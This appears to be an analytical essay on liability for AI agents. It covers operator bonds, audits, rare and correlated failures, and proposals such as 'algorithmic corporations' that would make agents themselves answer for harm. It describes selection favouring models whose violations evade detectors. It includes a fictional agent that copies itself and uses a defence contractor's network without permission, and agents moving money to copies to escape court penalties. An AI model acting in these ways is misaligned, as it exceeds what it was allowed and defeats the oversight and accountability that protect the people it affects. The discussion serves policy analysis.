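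In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the danger is real only for systems that reproduce without human supervision. He and Simon Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that such systems could be a grave danger if they were superintelligent. But he compares today's AI to domestic animals, because people decide which models to keep. Developers retrain models that appear deceptive, so until now deception has counted against a model. He also argues that many breeders with different tastes are unlikely to produce the same bad trait, and that chess programs now play far better than people but are no harder to control than before.

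Operators choosing between bonded models are breeders in Boudry's sense, and the example doesn't require a model to escape or to want anything. But breeders can select only on what they see. Developers can retrain against the deception they notice, but they don't notice model C's violations. Boudry's point about varied tastes also becomes weaker if every operator uses the same bond and verifier, because they will all select against the same detectable violations.

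### Audits and varied detectors

Audits can find violations that no user would have reported. Suppose an auditor re-examines a random sample of tasks and finds 80% of the violations in them. The operator forfeits $10,000 for each violation that either the auditor or a user proves.

| Share of tasks audited | Expected forfeiture, model B | Expected forfeiture, model C | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
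| None | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| 10% | $5.40 | $12.60 | $7.20 |
| 50% | $7.00 | $43.00 | $36.00 |
| All | $9.00 | $81.00 | $72.00 |

Even a 10% audit makes model C the worse choice unless it earns over $7.20 more per task. The difference in harm is $90, so much of the problem remains. Auditing half the tasks might cost more than it saves.

A cheaper method is to audit 10% of the tasks and set the forfeiture by the standard rule, which divides the harm by the chance of having to pay. The auditor would find 8% of all violations, so the operator would forfeit $125,000 for each one found, instead of the ordinary amount. This would cost the operator an average of $100 per task with model C and $10 with model B. The operator would learn more slowly, though, because even model C would cause a forfeiture only once in 1,250 tasks on average.

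All of this assumes that the auditor is equally good at finding every kind of violation. If its test tends to miss one kind, operators will gradually come to favour models whose violations are of that kind. Adding a second auditor that also finds 80% of violations raises the share found to 96% if its misses are independent of the first auditor's, but adds nothing if it misses the same violations.

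If the developer trains its next model on everything the auditor caught, the training may remove only the faults that auditor looks for, as happened with the bad payments. One precaution is to withhold one auditor's detailed findings from the developer and use them only to decide forfeitures. The developer then can't fix the particular faults in those findings, so it would be unwise to withhold every auditor's findings.

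Eicher's simulation gives some support to combining measures. Making the test score a better guide to real value reduced the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but it also lowered the models' scores, which Eicher considers economically costly. Changing the test questions to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the models' real value when it was the only change. When Eicher combined both measures with random variation between generations, the deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, real value rose and scores stayed about the same. Eicher did not test the measures in pairs, so two of them might have been enough.

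### Rare disasters

No amount of auditing helps much with a violation that hardly ever happens. If model D causes a disaster once in a million tasks, and each disaster does $100 million of damage, its expected harm is $100 per task, the same as model A's. But an operator that runs 10,000 tasks a year has only a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

If model D also earns a dollar more per task than a safer model, the operator makes an extra $10,000 a year and will probably look shrewd for a decade. Other operators may then copy its choice of model. Alchian expected firms to imitate whatever successful firms seem to have in common, and he warned that a long run of success can be pure luck. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair stops when the players are level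 again. After ten years of tossing for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and in each pair one player would have been ahead since the first toss by luck alone.

Pooling claims helps less here than it did with model A. A surety that covers 100 such operators would see a million tasks a year and have a 63% chance of seeing a disaster in the first year. It would learn that something was wrong only after $100 million of damage. Testing has the same difficulty, and Müller and colleagues similarly say that judging AI systems by their behaviour limits testing for rare catastrophic failures.

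Deterrence can work before any disaster happens. An operator that has $100 million at stake and believes the one-in-a-million estimate will count an expected loss of up to $100 per task against model D from the first day. Few operators could post that much, and the estimate may be wrong, but it can influence the choice of model before anyone gets hurt. Selection could start earlier if operators also counted near misses, such as dangerous tool calls that a filter blocked. Near misses are more common than disasters, but they are a useful guide only if they have the same causes.

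### Copies that fail together

Copies of a model have the same faults, so a thousand operators running one model do not provide a thousand separate trials. Pilgrim and colleagues had the same problem with their data. They recorded 15,000 answers, but agents descended from the same prompt behaved so similarly that the researchers based their main comparisons on ten runs per market.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives an idea of how much information is lost. If r is the correlation between any two copies' failures, then n copies are worth about

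n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent ones. With 1,000 copies and a correlation of only 0.1, that comes to about ten. A year without forfeitures at a thousand firms would then be much weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

The losses also arrive together. Suppose each of the 1,000 operators has a 1% chance per year of forfeiting $10,000. If the failures are independent, about ten operators forfeit each year, and a surety can cover them by charging each operator $100. If a single fault makes every copy fail at once, the surety pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 million in the other. Keeping $10 million available at 10% a year costs $1,000 per operator, ten times the expected forfeiture.

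Selection can itself cause this by reducing the variety of agents in use. In eight of the ten runs where Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, all 20 agents at the end descended from a single original. In the market with fines, about five of the original lines survived on average. If operators all switch to the model with the fewest proven violations, they could end up dependent on one model, with few alternatives left when its hidden fault appears.

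A surety could discourage its clients from concentrating on one model by charging more for a model as more of them adopt it. If the 1,000 operators were spread evenly over four models with unrelated faults, the surety would need to hold only $2.5 million to cover the failure of any one model, and the cost of holding it would fall to $250 per operator. The chance of two models failing in the same year would be about one in 1,700.

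## The case for penalising the agent itself

A forfeited bond may lead an operator to restrict, retrain or replace its agent, but the agent that broke the promise loses nothing of its own. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need penalties that reach the agent as well. They compare the current situation to a legal system that can punish only Wal-Mart when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage.

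Punishing Wal-Mart would make sense if a manager had ordered the killings, or if the company could easily have spotted the danger when it hired the employee. But managers usually can't tell which employee is planning a murder, or watch everyone all the time. The employee knows what he is planning and can prevent it by not doing it. If the law couldn't threaten him, it would lose the easiest way to prevent the killings.

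### The argument step by step

The first premise is that operators often don't know what their agents are trying to achieve. Developers reward a model for some outputs and penalise it for others, and the model generalises from those examples in ways that nobody can fully predict. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room but thinks the bedroom is allowed. So an agent may surprise even a careful operator. Watching everything the agent does would prevent this, but, as Kolt also points out, it would undo what delegation saves.

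The agent, by contrast, can easily refrain from a violation. If it is about to email customer records to a stranger, it can tell without a monitoring system. This premise is convincing for deliberate violations but weaker for mistakes, which the agent doesn't know it is making. A penalty might still give it a reason to check more carefully.

The last premise is that the agent has goals that a loss would set back. Arbel and colleagues call this the "resource constraint thesis". An agent needs computing power to pursue any goal, and it often needs money, data or a licence too. An agent that manages a warehouse can't restock the shelves from an empty account, and it can't run if nobody pays for its computing. So a competent agent should avoid actions that would probably lose it more resources than they gain. The agent has to recognise that it will achieve less without the resources, but it doesn't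 have to be conscious or afraid.

If all of these premises hold, penalties on humans fail to prevent some harm that the agent could easily have avoided, and the law should be able to penalise the agent as well as, or instead of, its operator. The argument depends on agents changing their conduct when their resources are at stake.

In Shavell's terms, the proposal gives the agent some assets to lose. Suppose an agent has a $10,000 budget for a long project, and breaking a promise would save it $3,000. If there is a 50% chance that a court will take $8,000, the expected loss is $4,000, so the agent does better by keeping the promise. But if breaking the promise would save $6,000, the agent is still judgment-proof, because even a 50% chance of losing the whole budget is an expected loss of only $5,000.

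The timing of the penalty also matters. A booking agent whose only goal is to get one passenger onto one flight may finish before anybody files a claim. A penalty three weeks later wouldn't set back that goal, because the agent would already have achieved it. The threat should therefore work best on agents with long projects or ongoing goals, such as keeping a warehouse stocked.

### Finding the right agent

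A penalty on the agent requires thick identity, which picks out the agent itself as a lasting target. Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain the difficulty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. If the twins instead have the same goals and don't mind which of them achieves those goals, Anna will happily confess to what Betty did, or hand all her money to Betty before a court can take it. To deter them, the law has to treat the twins as two agents when Betty doesn't care about Anna, and as one when they share goals in this way.

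It is much harder to tell which case applies with AI agents. In a fictional example set in 2030, a homeowner asks an agent to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a group of cheaper agents to test nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheaper agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that approved the connection.

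Thin identity would be enough to find a responsible human, though even that is difficult here. Penalising the agent would also require knowing whether the eighteen copies shared a goal. If they did, deleting one would hardly matter to the rest. If each cared only about its own task, taking money from all of them would penalise seventeen agents for what one did. Agents can also change gradually as developers update their weights and operators edit their instructions, so the agent a court penalises may differ from the one that caused the harm. Researchers can't reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, so they have to infer them from behaviour.

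### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose to avoid most of these questions with a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp. AI agents would run it, and humans identified in a public record would own it. The A-corp could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name.

The owner would first give an AI manager a digital certificate, which works like a signature that others can't forge. Every legally recognised act of the A-corp would have to carry it. The manager could give other agents narrower permissions, such as inspecting network settings without changing them or spending up to $100. A bank or supplier could check each permission against a public registry within milliseconds. They wouldn't need to know how many agents there were or whether yesterday's agent was the same as today's. If an agent with a valid permission did something harmful,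 the A-corp would have to pay and couldn't blame a subordinate.

The certificates supply thin identity by connecting each act to an A-corp and its human owners. Thick identity is supposed to develop by itself, first through incentives. The manager needs the A-corp's money for its own goals, so it should share full control only with agents with the same goals. Suppose the manager is instructed to book a flight to Istanbul, and a copy of it is instructed to book one to Copenhagen. The manager might let the copy research taxis to the airport but deny it access to the bank account. If the copy proved reliable, the manager could give it more authority. The manager could even employ agents with quite different goals in return for some of the A-corp's computing power.

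Managers will sometimes trust the wrong agent. When they do, Arbel and colleagues expect the managers and the agent to compete to spend the A-corp's money on their own goals until it runs out. The A-corps that survive will be those whose controlling agents agree on their goals. A penalty on such an A-corp would set back a stable set of goals, so its managers would have a reason to prevent violations.

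This is an ingenious way to avoid having to read an agent's goals, but stable goals need not be good ones. An A-corp whose agents all want to defraud pensioners is still coherent. It would respond only to penalties it expected to suffer, and selection would favour A-corps whose violations nobody could prove, as it did with model C. An owner can also keep a badly run A-corp from failing by repeatedly adding money, or leave its agents with little to lose by withdrawing the profits every week.

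The certificates also work better for contracts than for break-ins, because a seller can insist on seeing an agent's certificate, while an agent that breaks into a server has no reason to sign anything. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary use would not be enough, partly because some victims, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, never choose whom to deal with. They would eventually require agents that deal with the public to act through A-corps, and businesses to check their credentials. That would hinder unregistered agents, but investigators would still need other evidence to connect one to a break-in.

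Much of the technology already exists, since websites and company software use similar certificates and permissions. Wyoming and Tennessee also provide some legal precedent by recognising online organisations partly governed by software, although A-corps would not need the blockchains that such organisations often use.

### Limited liability and the owner's supervision

The owner of an A-corp would normally lose no more than the money invested in it, which reduces the owner's incentive to supervise. An example is the earlier model with good controls (k = 0.5 per $1,000), a 10% initial risk, certain detection and $500,000 of harm per violation.

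| Most the owner can lose | Spending on supervision | Remaining risk | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $0 | 10% | $50,000 |
| $50,000 | $1,800 | 4% | $20,000 |
| $500,000 | $6,400 | 0.4% | $2,000 |

An owner who invests less than $20,000 has no financial reason to supervise the agent. An owner who invests $50,000 spends some money on supervision but leaves ten times as much risk as one who is liable for the full harm. The agent's own restraint would then have to prevent nine out of ten of the remaining violations for the A-corp to be as safe as it would be under full liability.

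Arbel and colleagues answer that limited liability still leaves the owner with something to lose. Courts could also make owners pay more for putting too little money into the A-corp, mixing its assets with their own or using it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the harm would remain liable for it, as would anyone who negligently created a dangerous system. Limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, which would make their agents easier to trace. The proposal doesn't depend on limited liability, and Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

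Their other reason is that making an owner pay deters nothing when the owner could not practicably have prevented the harm. This is less persuasive, because the owner could have decided not to run the agent. In the example, the owner with $50,000 at stake expects to pay about $3,800 for supervision and forfeitures, so the owner profits from running an agent that earns $5,000 even though its expected harm is $20,000. Under full liability, the owner would expect to pay about $8,400 and would not run the agent.

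Many operators are companies and already have limited liability. The A-corp would change more for individuals who run agents in their own names, and for large firms. Passengers can now claim against a whole airline, but if the airline moved its booking agent into an A-corp with $50,000, they could claim only that sum for harm the agent did. Requiring each A-corp to hold enough money to cover the harm it might do would reduce this problem, but somebody would then have to lock up that money, as with an operator's bond.

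### Objections to penalising software

Other legal scholars, including Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), would keep responsibility with people. According to Desai and Riedl, Ayres and Balkin want the law to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, while accepting that programs don't really have intentions. They mainly ask which people should be responsible for using AI, and under what conditions. If an agent published a damaging falsehood, a court could therefore judge the post much as it would judge a person's, then make a human or a firm pay.

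That would stop an operator from escaping any law that requires intent by pointing out that its software had none. It also fits strict forfeiture, which ignores intent. It doesn't directly answer the Wal-Mart argument, though, because some harm would remain that no human could have prevented at a reasonable cost. Ayres and Balkin's approach would make someone pay for that harm but would give the agent no reason to avoid it.

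Desai and Riedl doubt that penalising an AI agent would deter it. They write that software "is not cognizant of penalties in the way a rational human is", and warn against confusing negative feedback in training with pain. They also worry that treating software as a legal person would shield firms from liability. Air Canada tried something like this after its chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could get a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable.

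If the chatbot had been an A-corp with its own assets, the airline's argument would have sounded less absurd. Arbel and colleagues would still apply the ordinary rule that people are bound by agents they authorise to negotiate for them, so the airline might have had to honour the discount anyway. This rule gives less protection to a stranger who has no contract with anyone involved.

Desai and Riedl would rely more on the software that agents have to use. An agent can't buy two pints of blueberries unless a shop's system accepts the order, and that system can reject any payment above a set limit. Such limits have the considerable advantage of working even if the agent doesn't care about anything. But like other permissions, they can't stop an agent from misusing access it needs for its work. The A-corp's certificates are limits of the same kind, so a government could adopt them and the registry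 without expecting agents to respond to fines.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous conference submission on the website of the researcher Inyoung Cheong, goes further and argues that AI agents "cannot feel deterrence". It gives the example of a seller who wants to hide a crack in a house. A human estate agent might refuse because he could lose his licence or be sued. An AI agent with no safety training would write the false description, while one with a rule against assisting fraud would refuse. The provider chose that rule, so changing the AI agent's behaviour means getting the provider to act.

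The paper also points out that AI agents can't hold property or forfeit licences. This is true now, but the A-corp is meant to change that. And an agent might respond to a loss without feeling anything, just as a chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely.

A harder problem for the A-corp is that the developer, the host, the operator and the user all impose rules on the agent. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that the agent's loyalties would be divided even if the law made it a person. An agent balancing several sets of instructions may not have the stable goals that the A-corp relies on. Penalising the A-corp would also leave in place any instruction that caused the violation, unless the person who wrote it had money at stake.

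Penalties on providers also have drawbacks. The paper warns that a provider worried about liability might discard its logs, or split its system across several countries so that no part of it seems responsible.

### Copies under a new name

If a court takes all of an A-corp's money, somebody can copy the agent's weights, instructions and memories to another computer and register a new A-corp. The new company would have a clean record, and its agent would carry on with the same project.

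Arbel and colleagues argue that a copy without resources achieves nothing, and compare weights sitting in a folder to DNA in a test tube. An agent has to give up some of its own assets to fund a copy. Computing companies may refuse to deal with an unregistered copy because they couldn't enforce a contract with it. Registering and funding a new A-corp would cost money too.

These obstacles would discourage an agent from making copies for no reason, but an agent that expects to lose everything gives up very little by moving its money to a copy first. Courts can sometimes reverse such transfers if they discover them in time. A human owner can also fund the copy, as a phoenix operator funds a new company. If a court takes $50,000 and the owner gives the copy another $50,000, the project loses only the time it takes to move.

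How much the original agent cares about this depends on its goal. If it wants to finish the project itself, a copy's success doesn't achieve that. But if it only wants the project finished, a copy's success is just as good, and the penalty deters the agent only to the extent that the copy would have fewer resources.

Leibo and colleagues treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community can divide up, so an AI agent could be subject to sanctions even if it had no vote and nobody believed it was conscious. New Zealand did something similar in 2017 when it made the Whanganui River a legal person without claiming that it had a mind. An agent would need an "address", a stable name that people could use to identify it, communicate with it and penalise it. This could be an entry in an official register or a cryptographic address.

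The proposal is meant for agents that outlive their owners. When such an agent causes harm, a court could seize its working capital or "arrest" its software, much as a maritime court arrests a ship. In these cases the proposal could do more than an operator's bond, because seizing the agent's money might stop the agent as well as compensate victims, even if the threat of seizure had never affected its behaviour.

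A ship can be in only one harbour at a time, but an agent can run as several copies, so a court that arrests one copy may leave others running. Arresting every copy of the model would be far too broad, since thousands of unrelated businesses may use the same weights. Arresting only the copies with the same instructions and memories would be too narrow, because a few edits would make a new copy look different. An address attached to money is more useful than one attached to software, because no copy can use money that a court has seized.

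### Comparing the two targets

| | Operator | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Knows the business and can read the logs, but often not the agent's goals | Knows what it is about to do, but may not realise that it is a mistake |
| Control | Can restrict, replace or switch off the agent, but is often too slow to stop a single act | Can refrain from a deliberate violation immediately |
| Ability to pay | Has its own assets, unless it is a shell company | Has nothing now; an A-corp would have whatever its owner invested and whatever it earned |
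| Ease of identification | Usually has a legal name, though it may hide or disappear | Can be copied, divided or edited; an A-corp would have a registered name |
| Response to money | Most firms want to avoid losing it | Depends on whether the agent needs it for an unfinished goal and acts accordingly |

If penalties should fall on whoever knows most about a violation and has the most control over it, the agent is a better target than its operator when it deliberately breaks a promise, particularly if the violation takes less than a second. For accidents, the operator is usually the better target, because it can test the agent beforehand and limit the damage a mistake could do.

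The difference in ability to pay is smaller than it looks, because an A-corp's initial money comes from its human owner. An operator could get part of the same effect without any new law by giving its agent a fixed budget for computing and tools and deducting some of each forfeiture from it. The agent would then have something to lose if it needed the money for its work. But the operator would have to resist topping up the budget, which would be tempting whenever the agent was in the middle of a profitable job.

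For now, operators are easier to identify than agents, which favours penalising the operator. A registry of A-corps would narrow this gap for agents that sign their actions, but it would not help with copied agents or unsigned break-ins.

Whether the agent responds to the threat of losing money matters most, because otherwise its advantages in information and control are useless. If agents do respond, a law could penalise both agent and operator, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend for firms and their employees, and subtract what the agent pays from what the operator owes. If they don't, the operator's liability is the only incentive left, so it would be a mistake to limit that liability before knowing whether agents respond.
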